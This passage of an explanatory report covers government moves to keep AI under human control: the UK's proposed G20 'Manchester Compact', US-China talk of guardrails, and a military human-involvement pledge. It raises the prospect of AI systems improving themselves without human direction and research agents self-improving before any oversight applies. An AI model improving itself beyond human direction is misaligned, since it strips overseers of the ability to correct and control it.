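The day after Kavukcuoglu's interview, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out Britain's plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

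"Always" is stronger than "never completely give up", and independent checks would add something Kavukcuoglu's promise lacks. But a compact among the G20 would need the agreement of governments that want their own companies to win. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Google DeepMind is based in London, so if the international talks are slow, it could go through many rounds of self-improvement before British law requires any oversight of them.

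The United States and China have used similar language. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (2026) reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

The only specific commitment from the talks was about weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released afterwards included this. Even if both countries keep to the commitment, it would not cover a company's research agents. The talks would be of practical value to Google if they led to an agreement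 that also slowed its Chinese competitors, because that would weaken the argument that American laboratories would fall behind if they waited for their reviewers.
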